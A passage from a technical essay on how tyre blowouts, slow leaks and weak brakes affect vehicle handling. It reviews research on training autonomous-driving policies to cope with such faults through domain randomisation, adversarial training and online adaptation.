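where $T$ is the distance between the left and right wheels and $h$ is the height of the centre of gravity. The hatchback that Li, Chen and colleagues simulated would need 1.55 g, so on a flat road its tyres would slide first. A truck 1.9 metres between the wheels, with its centre of gravity at 1.4 metres, tips at 0.68 g. Stack the cargo so that the centre of gravity rises to 2.1 metres, and it tips at 0.45 g. The 130-metre bend at 25 m/s requires 0.49 g, so this truck would roll over while its tyres still had grip. Real trucks tip somewhat earlier because their suspension and tyres give.

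A load that can shift is worse than a fixed one. *Blowout Resistant Tire Study for Commercial Highway Vehicles* (Bareket, Blower and MacAdam, 2000) describes a propane tanker that was taking a curve at high speed when an outside trailer tyre blew. The cargo shifted and overturned the truck.

### A blowout, step by step

A tyre can lose its air within 0.1 seconds, according to studies that Li, Huang and colleagues reviewed. The deflated tyre then rolls with more drag than the others. Because this drag acts on one side of the car, it creates a yaw moment, a twisting force that turns the car about its vertical axis:

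$$M = \frac{T}{2}\,\Delta F,$$

where $\Delta F$ is the extra drag.

Weiss and Paver (2016), in *Friction Tire Testing of a Run-Flat Condition Sport Utility Vehicle (SUV) Tire*, measured the drag by letting an SUV coast on a rough asphalt road. It slowed at 0.0263 g with all tyres at 38 psi and at 0.0435 g with the right rear tyre at about 3 psi. Scaled to the 1,500 kg car, the difference of 0.0172 g is about 253 N. With 1.6 metres between the wheels, the yaw moment is

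$$M = 0.8 \times 253 \approx 200\ \text{N·m}.$$

In the bicycle model, keeping the car straight against this pull takes only 0.1° of steering at the front wheels, or about 2° at the steering wheel of a typical car.

Many simulations assume a much stronger pull. Li, Chen and colleagues multiplied rolling resistance by thirty, and Li, Huang and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.014 to 0.42. A thirtyfold increase gives about 1,100 N·m on the example car, more than five times the value from the coasting test. Other measurements also suggest lower drag. *Deceleration Rates of Vehicles with Disabled Tires* (Koch, Beauchamp and Pentecost, 2017) reviews tests in which whole vehicles, while coasting, slowed at 0.03–0.07 g with a flat front tyre and 0.02–0.04 g with a flat rear one. Training a policy only with the thirtyfold increase would expose it to blowouts that pull harder than most real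 ones.

Peeling tread is an exception. Koch and colleagues cite two tests in which the vehicle slowed at about 0.25 g while the tread was coming off. If all the extra drag acted at one wheel, it would produce a moment of about 2,600 N·m on the example car, and the steering wheel would have to turn 16–21° to correct for it.

A car can drift away from a flat tyre even though the tyre's drag pulls it the other way. Carmakers often set the two wheels of an axle to point slightly inwards or outwards, and their sideways forces cancel until one tyre fails. In a simulation by Li, Chen and colleagues at 100 km/h, a car with front wheels pointing 0.5° outwards drifted away from the blown front tyre. Their experiments on a scaled test vehicle confirmed that a vehicle does not always drift towards the blowout. A fixed rule such as "steer away from the flat tyre" could therefore make the drift worse,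 whereas feedback from the car's actual motion works whichever way the car drifts.

### Front tyres, rear tyres and surprise

Drivers can usually manage the pull from a failed tyre on a straight road. *Objective Measurement of Vehicle Steering and Handling Performance* (2013) describes tests in which a device fired a shotgun shell into a tyre at freeway speed. The vehicles pulled slightly towards the deflated tyre and needed a small steering correction. In *A Comparison of 25 High Speed Tire Disablements*, Beauchamp, Koch and Thornton (2013) ran 25 full-scale tests on a straight road at 80–130 km/h, mostly with tread peeling off a rear tyre. The vehicles moved 8 to 69 cm sideways, the drivers turned the steering wheel by 6° to 32°, and every vehicle stayed in its lane. However, the drivers knew that the tyre would fail.

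Ranney and colleagues tested how drivers respond when a rear tyre loses its tread, with and without warning. They put 108 people in a motion simulator at about 121 km/h, in one of three versions of an SUV, and simulated the tread loss twice. Drivers lost control in 55% of the trials when the failure was unexpected and in 20% when it was expected. Nobody braked first in the surprise trials. Two-thirds steered first, and 66% of those drivers lost control. Drivers who braked first stopped safely 94% of the time, but they had all been warned, so braking may not be the only reason.

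The SUV's design mattered even more. Drivers lost control in 10% of trials in the version with the most understeer, 35% in the middle one and 68% in the one with the least. In a right turn with the left rear tread missing, the last version's understeer gradient fell from 2.4 to −1.17 degrees per g. For an assumed wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the steering formula implies that a given steering angle eventually turns this damaged SUV more than 15 times as sharply as the healthy one at 121 km/h, but only about 3.6 times as sharply at 90 km/h. These ratios are rough, since Ranney and colleagues caution that the bicycle model fits poorly when a turn shifts load onto the damaged tyre, but they still show why slowing down before steering helps so much.

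The simulated tyre was probably worse than most real ones. In a separate simulation at 97 km/h, the three SUVs spun when the steering wheel reached 26°, 20° and 15°, but Beauchamp and colleagues turned it further in some tests without losing control. This may be partly because their corrections were brief, while the simulation increased the angle slowly. *Steering and Handling Performance Following a Full Tire Tread Belt Separation* (Tandy, Ault and Pascarella, 2012) also found that a tyre without tread reduced every test vehicle's handling capacity, but all of them could still steer or brake to a stop.

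A front blowout makes the car understeer, so it is less likely to spin but may run wide in a bend. Mahajan (2025), in *Handling Performance Analysis of Run-Flat and Standard Tires Using Pacejka Tire Model*, simulated a front tyre going flat in a steady turn at 22 m/s. On standard tyres, the steering reached its limit and the car ran more than 10 metres wide, compared with less than half a metre on run-flat tyres, which have stiff sidewalls that support the car without air. The 10-metre figure may be unreliable, because the thesis models the standard tyre with a higher peak sideways force when flat than when inflated.

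On heavy trucks, front blowouts appear to be more dangerous than blowouts on other axles. Bareket and colleagues reviewed fatal truck crashes from 1995 to 1997 and found that the driver had lost control in 34 of 35 front-axle blowouts, but in only 3 of 12 on other axles. These data leave out blowouts that ended safely, so the true rates of lost control are lower. In older road tests they describe, a loaded truck at 80 km/h drifted about 0.7 metres within six seconds, and its driver had to turn the steering wheel by up to about 180°. Kodiak's *Tire Blowouts* reports that its self-driving truck stayed in its lane after a front tyre burst, so automated control can manage at least some cases.

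### Slow leaks

A slow leak changes the car's motion very little at first. Weiss and Paver measured the same drag at 20 psi as at 38, and it rose only at 10 psi, to 0.0325 g. A policy that relied only on how quickly the car slows when coasting would miss a tyre that had lost almost half its pressure. A working pressure monitor should warn well before the pressure falls that far.

The main danger of an underinflated tyre is overheating, because the tyre flexes more as it rolls. After the runs at about 3 psi, the sidewall was too hot to touch. Bareket and colleagues describe a 1973 crash in which a nail caused a slow leak in a truck's front tyre. The sidewall overheated and failed, and the truck crossed into oncoming traffic. Driving on with a slow leak can therefore cause a blowout, even though the car still handles almost normally.

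### What the car already corrects

Most modern cars have control systems that act between the policy's commands and the wheels. Anti-lock brakes release pressure at a wheel that is about to lock, so the tyre keeps rolling and can still steer the car. They help when the policy brakes too hard for the available grip, but they cannot add force to a weak brake.

Electronic stability control uses the car's speed and steering angle to calculate how fast it should be turning, assuming the cornering stiffness of healthy tyres. If the car turns faster or slower than this, the system brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power. With a flat rear tyre, it would typically brake the outer front wheel to slow the rotation. This makes the damaged car respond more like the healthy one on which the policy trained, so a simulator without stability control misrepresents how both cars respond. Stability control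 relies on the brakes, so a brake fault can reduce its ability to compensate for a tyre fault.

Electronic stability control has limits even with good brakes. Tandy, Tandy and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Electronic Stability Control*, tested four vehicles with a rear tyre that had lost its tread and found that some steering inputs overwhelmed the system. The vehicles were models from 2000 to 2003, and newer systems may do better. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, point out that stability control does not steer, so it cannot recover a car that is already skidding. They trained a policy in simulation to steer against the skid while avoiding obstacles. Ordinary imitation learning is poorly suited to this task because even skilled drivers rarely demonstrate it well.

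Some electric cars could compensate for a failed tyre by redistributing force among the wheels. *Unified Chassis Control of Electric Vehicles Considering Wheel Vertical Vibrations* simulates a car braking at about 0.6 g from 120 km/h when its front-left tyre loses all its force. The controller shifted that force to the other three tyres and kept the intended total force and yaw moment. With stability control alone and no steering, the car left its lane. Redistribution works only while the other tyres have spare grip, so it would not work for a car already braking at its limit.

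### Correctable faults and lost capability

Let $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ be the set of accelerations, forwards and sideways, that a car in condition $\theta$ can produce. A fault is correctable if every acceleration in the plan lies within this set, because some sequence of commands can then carry out the plan. Otherwise, the policy needs a different plan.

The same fault can therefore be correctable at one moment and not the next. With half the braking force, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² needs only a firmer press of the pedal, while a stop at 6 m/s² is impossible. The steady pull of a flat tyre is correctable on a straight road, but the tyre's lost grip may not be correctable in a bend.

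In the earlier example, a slightly lower speed was enough to save the car with the weak brake, because the deceleration needed to stop in a given distance grows with the square of speed. The sideways grip needed to take a bend also grows with the square of speed, so a bend that needs all of a healthy car's grip needs only a quarter of it at half the speed.

Slowing down does not compensate for front wheels that no longer turn as far as they should, as in the altered car mentioned earlier. The tightest possible turn stays too wide at any speed, so the car needs a wider path or another route.

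The part of the system that chooses the speed and path therefore needs information about lost capability before a hard stop or sharp bend, because the car must already be going more slowly when it begins the manoeuvre.

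## Does training on many altered vehicles make a policy robust?

A policy that has only driven a healthy car has never had a reason to slow down because of weak brakes. Simulation is a cheap way to supply that experience. Domain randomisation means training a policy in simulation on many randomly altered vehicles and conditions instead of one. It works as a loop:

1. Engineers choose the fault parameters $\theta$ to vary, such as braking force, and a distribution $p(\theta)$ over their values.
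2. At the start of each simulated drive, or episode, the simulator draws one set of values from $p(\theta)$.
3. The policy drives that car until the episode ends, and the simulator records the rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely. The loop then returns to step 2.

Over $N$ episodes, the average reward approximates the expectation over vehicle conditions:

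$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi,\theta_i).$$

The choice of $p(\theta)$ determines how much the policy trains on each kind of car and how much each kind counts in the average. If the brakes fail on one trip in 100,000 and the simulator samples failures at that rate, a million episodes will include only about ten with failed brakes, which is probably too few to learn from.

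Engineers can sample a fault more often than it really occurs. If they then weight each episode by the ratio of its real probability to its sampling probability, the policy gets more practice on damaged cars but the objective stays the same. Without that correction, the objective changes and the policy becomes more cautious.

### Two sets of brakes, one policy

Suppose a car always has 50 metres of clear road ahead. Healthy brakes slow it at 8 m/s² and weak ones at 4 m/s². Ignoring delays, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) with healthy brakes and 20 m/s (72 km/h) with weak ones. If it brakes from 28 m/s with weak brakes, it is still travelling at 71 km/h when it reaches the end of the clear road.

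Now suppose the policy has no information about its brakes, so it has to choose one speed for both cars. It earns one point per m/s of speed, every trip includes one emergency stop, and a crash costs $C$ points. If a fraction $q$ of trips have weak brakes, the average scores are

$$\text{slow: } 20, \qquad \text{fast: } 28 - qC.$$

The fast policy scores best on average whenever $qC$ is below 8. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points, training produces the fast policy unless more than 8% of the simulated cars have weak brakes. If the penalty is 10,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.08%. Speeds between 20 and 28 m/s are never optimal, because they earn less than the fast policy and crash just as often.

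A penalty that depends on crash severity can produce a compromise. If the penalty is the square of the impact speed in m/s and 2% of cars have weak brakes, the best single speed is 25 m/s. Its average score is 20.5, compared with 20.3 at 28 m/s and 20 at 20 m/s. A policy that drives at 25 m/s still hits the obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on one trip in fifty.

The shape of the distribution also matters. If the simulator draws the braking limit uniformly between 4 and 8 m/s², the best speed is 20 m/s for any fixed crash penalty above 10 points. A wide uniform range therefore teaches the policy to drive every car as if it had the worst brakes in the range, at 29% below the healthy car's speed.

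A policy that receives the braking limit as an input can drive each car at its own safe speed. It averages $28 - 8q$ points and never crashes. When 1% of trips have weak brakes, it averages 27.9 points, almost 8 more than the slow policy. A policy with memory might get part of this benefit by comparing its earlier brake commands with the car's response.

### Adversaries and curricula

The worst-case objective removes $q$ from the example, and the policy always drives at 20 m/s. In a realistic simulator nobody can try every possible disturbance, so researchers have trained a second network, the adversary, to look for the worst one. At each step, the adversary $\psi$ observes the state and adds a disturbance $d_t$ to the policy's command $a_t$:

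$$\max_\pi \min_\psi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, a_t + d_t), \qquad |d_t| \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $f$ is the simulated car's motion and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary against the new policy.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested adversarial training on a simulated car that kept or changed lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could add up to 0.6 m/s² to the acceleration command and 4° to the steering command, 20% of the maximum for each. Most of the policies trained this way were less safe and less efficient than one trained without an adversary. The adversary's best strategy was almost always to apply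 the largest disturbance allowed. Some policies became too cautious, others failed early in training and never recovered, and others overfitted to disturbances that were always that large.

One version did work. Its adversary earned extra reward for keeping its disturbances below the limit, which encouraged it to cause failures with the smallest disturbances possible. Each network also trained against the average of the other's past behaviour instead of its latest version. The resulting policy had no collisions under random disturbances or against a freshly trained adversary. It was also safer than the ordinary policy on a car with slower steering and on cars with different axle positions, and only slightly less efficient. The slower steering imitated a real test vehicle, but the test took place in simulation.

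That extra reward made the disturbances grow as the policy improved. A curriculum does something similar by deliberately changing the task's difficulty during training. By 2021, researchers had applied curricula to actuator failures in simulated legged robots, varying the severity of the failures as training progressed. Both methods have mostly fallen out of use for driving, and the larger projects of 2025 and 2026 instead draw their vehicle dynamics at random.

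### GIGAFLOW

The largest of these projects comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users in each simulated world. One network controls all of them, from pedestrians to trucks, and learns from all their experience. This method, called self-play, needs no recordings of human drivers. The policy receives a map and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, not camera images.

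Every 0.3 seconds the policy chooses a jerk $j_t$, the rate at which its acceleration should change. The simulator then computes the forward acceleration as

$$a_t = \text{clip}\big(a_{t-1} + C_{\text{throttle}}\, j_t\, \Delta t,\ \ -5,\ \ 2.5\, C_{\text{acc}}\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the result between the two limits. For each vehicle in each episode, the simulator draws $C_{\text{throttle}}$ and a similar steering factor between 0.8 and 1.25, with half of the draws below 1 and half above. It also varies the strongest forward acceleration (by a factor of 0.67 to 1.5), the top speed and the vehicle's size.

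The policy receives all of these numbers as inputs. This matters because the network has no memory, so it cannot compare its past commands with what the car did. The policy corresponds to the one with a brake reading in the two-brake example.

The policy uses at least some of this information well. In one test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed only the vehicle's dimensions. A compact vehicle made a U-turn, while a larger one, which cannot turn as tightly, made a three-point turn. A car whose front wheels can no longer turn fully would need the same change of plan. The result suggests that a single network can learn different plans for vehicles with different abilities, if it is given an accurate description of the vehicle.

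The same policy beat specialised planners on three simulated benchmarks, two of them based on recorded traffic. In long simulations it averaged over 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. For those runs, the team reduced the random noise in the vehicle dynamics and set every road user to prioritise safety.

"Robust" in the title therefore refers to unfamiliar maps, traffic and noisy observations, not to broken components, which none of these tests included. The training did not include weak brakes either, because every vehicle has the same braking limit of 5 m/s². A low $C_{\text{throttle}}$ only makes braking force build up more slowly. From 20 m/s, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 43.5 metres with a normal response and 44.6 metres with the slowest one. Halving the braking limit would add about 40 metres.

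Up to 5% of the simulated drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at random moments. The team excluded these malfunctioning drivers' experience from the training data, so the policy learned to avoid a malfunctioning vehicle without learning to drive one.

GIGAFLOW filters its training data in a way that could help with rare faults. As training progresses, ordinary driving dominates the data, and the policy has little left to learn from it. The team therefore discarded about 80% of the simulated steps, those whose outcomes were close to the network's predictions. The same filter would probably keep more of the drives in which a fault led to an outcome the network had not predicted, but only if the simulator included such faults.

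### Two successors

GIGAFLOW gives its policy exact information that a real car would have to extract from its sensors. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar policy on simplified images from four simulated cameras, over about 35 million km. It used GIGAFLOW's ranges for throttle and steering response and also gave the policy the values. In both, the limit on forward acceleration varies between vehicles but the limit on braking does not.

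In medium traffic, the camera policy drove 11.6 km per infraction, while a comparison policy drove 27.0 km. The comparison policy received exact positions from the simulator, even those of hidden road users, but not their speeds or its own offset and angle in the lane. Much of the gap came from red lights, which cover only a few pixels in the images. On unfamiliar road layouts from Waymo's recordings, however, the camera policy reached 86% of its goals, compared with 59% for the same comparison policy and 72% for one with full access to the simulator's data. These results cover perception and new roads, but not how the policy would drive a car outside the training ranges.

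Yin and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the two-brake problem, with a hidden car in place of a hidden fault. In simulation, policies approached blind corners. The policy with full access sped up when nothing was behind the corner. The camera policy could not tell an empty corner from an occupied one, so it approached both slowly. Weak brakes that a policy cannot detect should also make it drive slowly, if the training includes enough of them.

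In the other successor, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. They multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 and drew its friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, but gave the policy none of these values.

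The random factors were crucial when the team moved the policies to CARLA, where cars respond to commands in a more complicated way. Policies trained without them steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. This is good evidence that randomisation can help a policy control an unfamiliar car, even when the policy has no description of it. However, Sisask and colleagues give no scores for the policies that failed, and the CARLA car was not faulty.

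Their finished policies scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, while GIGAFLOW's scored 93. That gap is weak evidence about vehicle dynamics, because the team attributes it largely to other problems, such as wrong turns at junctions, ignored stop signs and a loophole in the penalty for running red lights. Their networks were also about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's.

The ranges were too narrow to include serious brake faults. The strongest braking command is 4 m/s², and the random factor changes it only to between 3.6 and 4.4 m/s². Even the lowest friction coefficient allows braking at 6.9 m/s², so friction never limits a stop in a straight line. Friction matters only in bends, where a car that enters too fast runs wide.

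### What randomisation costs

Training a policy on many altered vehicles can make it worse at driving the actual car. The clearest measurement comes from a real one-eighth-scale race car on a 17-metre indoor track. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained policies in simulation and ran them on the car without further training. During training they multiplied vehicle parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. They randomized only friction for some policies, and every parameter in the vehicle model, including mass and weight distribution, for others.

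Each policy drove 20 laps. As the range of friction widened, the laps became slower but the car strayed less from the track. Overall, randomising every parameter led to slower laps and more straying than randomising friction alone. The team chose to randomise only friction, with a 2% standard deviation. That policy's fastest clean lap took 5.56 seconds, compared with 5.85 seconds for an expert human driver.

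Their explanation is the same as in the two-brake example. The network had no memory or record of past actions to help it work out the car's dynamics, so it had to find one driving style that suited every simulated car. This accounts well for the slower laps but less well for the extra straying, since a cautious policy should stay on the track more easily. Perhaps some combinations of parameters were too different for one style to fit.

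Czechmanowski and colleagues also conclude that randomisation alone cannot fully compensate for an inaccurate simulator. When they left the motor and steering delays out of the simulation, the average lap time rose from 5.77 to 6.79 seconds.

The real car was in working order throughout, so the experiment measured tolerance of simulation errors, not of damage. The training also included almost no severe faults. With a 10% standard deviation, half of normal friction is five standard deviations below the mean, so friction would be that low or lower in only about one in 3.5 million draws.

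The evidence from full-size driving is weaker. In *DriveZero*, Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Xiaomi compared several self-play policies on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recorded traffic into simulated scenarios and scores policies from 0 to 100. One version trained with added perturbations, which were gaps in the record of recent observations, noise in the vehicle dynamics, and sudden braking by the car ahead. It averaged 92.29, while the version trained without these perturbations averaged 93.11.

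This small loss is hard to interpret. The team applied the three perturbations together, so the dynamics noise may not have caused it. Nearly all of the loss came from two small sets of 272 and 261 scenarios, while scores on the largest set of 1,118 barely changed. In a set of 272, a single scenario that falls from 100 to 0 lowers the average by almost 0.4 points. When the team also used data augmentation, the perturbations raised the average from 92.24 to 92.40.

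More importantly, the simulated test car had no faults. A benchmark like this can measure how much randomisation worsens driving in a normal car, but it cannot detect any benefit in a damaged one. Xiaomi's team evidently still considers randomisation worthwhile. *DriveZero* reports that they applied it extensively when training a policy for a small fleet of real cars, which they then tested in traffic. They published no comparison with an unrandomised policy on the road, so the effect of randomisation there is unknown.

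### Why random scaling is not a flat tyre

The table compares the alterations that these projects made during training.

| Project | What varies | Size of the change | Does the policy receive the values? | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Throttle and steering response | Factor of 0.8 to 1.25 | Yes | Simulation |
| Yin and colleagues | Throttle and steering response | Factor of 0.8 to 1.25 | Yes | Simulation |
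| Sisask and colleagues | Acceleration and steering commands; friction | Factor of 0.9 to 1.1; coefficient of 0.7 to 1.3 | No | Simulation |
| Czechmanowski and colleagues | Friction, or every vehicle parameter | Standard deviation of up to 10% | No | Real scaled car |
| Ma and colleagues | Disturbance added to acceleration and steering | Up to 20% of the maximum command | No | Simulation |

Most of these changes multiply a command or a parameter by a number near 1. That is a reasonable model of ordinary variation between cars, but real faults differ from it in several ways.

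Many faults are asymmetric. A flat tyre on the right drags the car to the right even when the steering is straight. Multiplying the steering command by a factor can't reproduce this pull, because it has no effect when the command is zero. An added disturbance like the one Ma and colleagues used can imitate the pull, and its limit of 4° is far more than the 0.1° of steering needed to offset a flat tyre's drag in the earlier example, but it leaves the tyre's grip unchanged. The simulators behind GIGAFLOW, DriveZero and the race car also use forms of the bicycle model, which merges the left and right wheels, so no range of parameters can represent a flat tyre on one side.

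A flat tyre's effect on steering also depends on speed. In the bicycle model, the damaged car turns more sharply than the healthy one by a factor of

$$\frac{L + K_{\text{healthy}}\, v^2}{L + K_{\text{flat}}\, v^2}$$

for the same steering angle. With the earlier example's flat rear tyre, the factor is 1.14 at 36 km/h but 2.4 at 90 km/h. GIGAFLOW's range includes the first value but not the second, and a factor that stays constant for the whole episode cannot represent both.

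Faults can also be sudden, but in these projects the altered dynamics mostly stay fixed for an episode, so the policy practises on cars that were already different when they set off. Suppose a policy receives its braking limit and has learned to drive a car with weak brakes at 20 m/s. If the brakes weaken while it is travelling at 28 m/s, it may have almost no experience of that situation, so an accurate brake reading would help less than it seems. The simulator can provide this experience by changing $\theta$ at a random time during the episode. The adversary of Ma and colleagues did change its disturbance from step to step, but only on an empty road.

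A single fault often changes several things at once. A flat front tyre adds drag on one side, weakens the steering and reduces the grip available for braking. If the simulator draws these effects independently, it will rarely produce them together. If each of four effects has a one-in-ten chance of being severe, all four will be severe in only one episode in 10,000, and even then they might affect different wheels. Independent draws also produce cars that could not exist, such as one that is much heavier than normal but easier to rotate. Training on those cars may worsen the policy's performance without preparing it for any real fault.

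A better method is to randomise the cause of a failure and compute its effects with a physical model. The simulator would pick a wheel, a tyre pressure and a moment of failure, then calculate the drag, stiffness and grip from a four-wheel model. For brakes, it would reduce the force at individual wheels or in a whole hydraulic circuit. Engineers don't need exact values for every parameter, because the simulator can sample a range. For example, published assumptions about flat tyres imply that between 10% and 75% of the cornering stiffness remains, and the simulator can sample that whole range.

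Even if the training faults were more realistic, the policy would still need information about the car's condition. If it cannot detect a flat tyre, training on many cars with flat tyres will teach it to take every bend as though a tyre might be flat.

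## Can the policy work out what has changed while it drives?

The car's motion gives evidence of a fault even when no sensor reports one. If a brake command that normally decelerates the car at 4 m/s² produces only 2 m/s², something has changed. In online adaptation, the policy uses such evidence to estimate the fault parameters while driving and adjusts its behaviour to them. Engineers have three main ways to build this.

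The oldest is a separate fault detector. A model of the healthy car predicts each measurement, and the detector tracks the residual, which is the gap between the measurement $y_t$ and the prediction $\hat{y}_t$:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t(\theta_0).$$

Detection means deciding whether the residual is too large to be noise, and isolation means deciding which part has failed. The system then switches to a controller designed for that fault. Engineers can read and test the diagnosis, but every fault needs its own signature and controller. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, call this approach brittle because there are quickly too many combinations of faults for a lookup table. Their simulated robot has eight thrusters that can each fail in three ways, so there are 7,458 combinations of one to four simultaneous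 failures.

An estimator replaces the list of faults with numbers. It takes the last $k$ observations and actions and gives the policy an estimate of the car's condition:

$$\hat{\theta}_t = g(o_{t-k:t},\, a_{t-k:t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, \hat{\theta}_t).$$

The policies in GIGAFLOW and *TerraTransfer* (2026) do not have to infer what has changed, because the simulator gives them the true values. *TerraTransfer* uses a modified version of GIGAFLOW's vehicle model.

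A policy with memory has no separate estimate. Its network carries a summary $h_t$ of everything so far, updates it at each step, and acts on it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t).$$

Information about weak brakes may be somewhere in $h_t$, but engineers cannot easily read it out.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Much of the later work on estimators builds on a study of a walking robot. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a 12 kg four-legged robot in two phases, entirely in simulation.

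In the first phase, the policy learned by trial and error with access to 17 numbers $e_t$ that describe the robot and the ground, such as payload, motor strength and friction. This is privileged training, which means giving a network information in simulation that it will not have in the real world. An encoder $\mu$ compressed the 17 numbers into eight:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t),$$

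where $x_t$ is the robot's measured state. In the second phase, a new network $\phi$ learned to recover $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of walking, by minimising

$$\big\lVert \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}) - z_t \big\rVert^2.$$

During this phase the robot walked using the estimator's output, which was poor at first, so the training data included stumbles as well as the smooth walking of a policy with full information. On the real robot, the estimator ran 10 times a second and the policy 100 times a second.

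In simulated tests where the conditions changed about once a second, the estimator gave the policy most of the benefit of knowing the true values. The policy with the estimator succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true values and 62.4% for one trained on the same variations but given no information about them.

Estimating the 17 physical numbers directly, instead of the eight compressed ones, gave only 56.5%, which is worse than making no estimate. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's motion, so the data cannot separate them. The compressed numbers only have to describe how the behaviour should change.

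The real robot carried up to 12 kg, although the training payloads stopped at 6 kg. With the estimator switched off, it mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. Each test had only about five trials. Training varied motor strength by only 10%, so the results are evidence about loads and terrain, not broken parts. *MAVEN* (2026) gives more direct evidence about partial failures on real hardware. Its quadrotor policy had to infer the loss of thrust in flight, and it kept flying fast and safely at every severity tested.

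### From legs to wheels

Driving research has long used privileged teachers, but mostly for perception. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a policy learned better from a teacher with perfect perception than from raw sensors alone. For vehicle dynamics, most of the progress since RMA has come from off-road robots, and the method has changed somewhat. Instead of feeding the estimate to a policy, several teams feed it to a model that predicts the vehicle's motion. A planner then uses the model to compare many possible commands. (On boats, *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps RMA's original design with a recurrent estimator.)

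Wang, Zhu and Johnson (2023), in *Pay Attention to How You Drive*, built a version that accounts for its own uncertainty. Their network summarises a four-wheeled robot's experience so far, and the model predicts a range of outcomes instead of one. The planner scores each candidate plan by averaging over its worst predicted outcomes. When the robot has little data, the predictions vary widely and it drives cautiously. It speeds up as it gathers more. Lap times improved by about 41% over a version that did not adapt. A car starting a trip with untested brakes should arguably behave the same way.

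*Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) describes a model that adapts to new terrain within seconds by updating only the weights of a few learned components. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that also learns in advance how quickly each parameter should change, replacing rates that engineers previously tuned by hand.

The best recent test on hardware used a one-fifth-scale truck. Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains*, gave their model the last five seconds of driving and made the truck pull a cart that it had never pulled in training. At 6 m/s the truck strayed from its path by an average of 0.23 metres, compared with 1.01 metres when it used a bicycle model with fixed parameters. The learned model led by a similar ratio on the road without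 the cart (0.11 against 0.56 metres), which weakens the evidence that it adapted to the cart.

In a more informative comparison, Rana and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on road data alone. It still received five seconds of history, but at 6 m/s on wet grass its error was 1.15 metres, compared with 0.63 metres for the version fine-tuned on several terrains. History helps a network only if it has learned in training what that history indicates. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes dynamics similar to those in training. An estimator that has never trained on a flat tyre will probably misidentify one, for example as slippery ground.

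### Correcting the command or changing the plan

Once the system has an estimate, it can either adjust its commands or choose a different plan. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in the simulated study cited earlier. They scaled the car's mass (normally 1,100 kg) and its maximum steering angle (normally 40°) to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times their training values. They tested each method for 100 episodes on each of the 25 combinations.

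They started with DreamerV3, a general method that learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains a policy on drives generated by that network. The resulting policy drove well near the centre of the grid but much worse on most of the altered cars, and it left the road in one with both values scaled to 0.75.

The first remedy corrects each command by inverse dynamics, using the formula given earlier. For steering, suppose the policy outputs a fraction $u$ of the maximum angle $\delta_{\max}$. To turn the altered car's wheels by the same angle, the correction is

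$$u' = u\,\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\delta'_{\max}}.$$

If the maximum steering angle halves, the corrected command $u'$ must be twice the original command $u$, which is possible only when $u$ is at most half of full steering. If the mass changes from $m$ to $m'$ and force is proportional to the command, the correction is $u' = u\,m'/m$. With 1.5 times the mass, the corrected command exceeds full throttle or brake only when the original command is above 67%.

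In the tests, this correction helped more with changes in mass than with reduced steering. A car that accelerates too slowly can still follow its path and arrive later, but a car that cannot turn tightly enough leaves the path. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, halving the maximum steering angle from 40° to 20° increases the minimum turning radius from 3.3 to 7.7 metres.

The second remedy therefore changes the planning. Because the study's own method, Vehicle Dynamics Embedded Dreamer, keeps the car's physics separate from the rest of the world model, it can swap in an altered car and imagine how the same traffic situation would unfold. The policy and its critic, a network that predicts future reward, both receive the ratio $c = \theta'/\theta$ of altered to original parameters. The critic's training loss combines the two cars:

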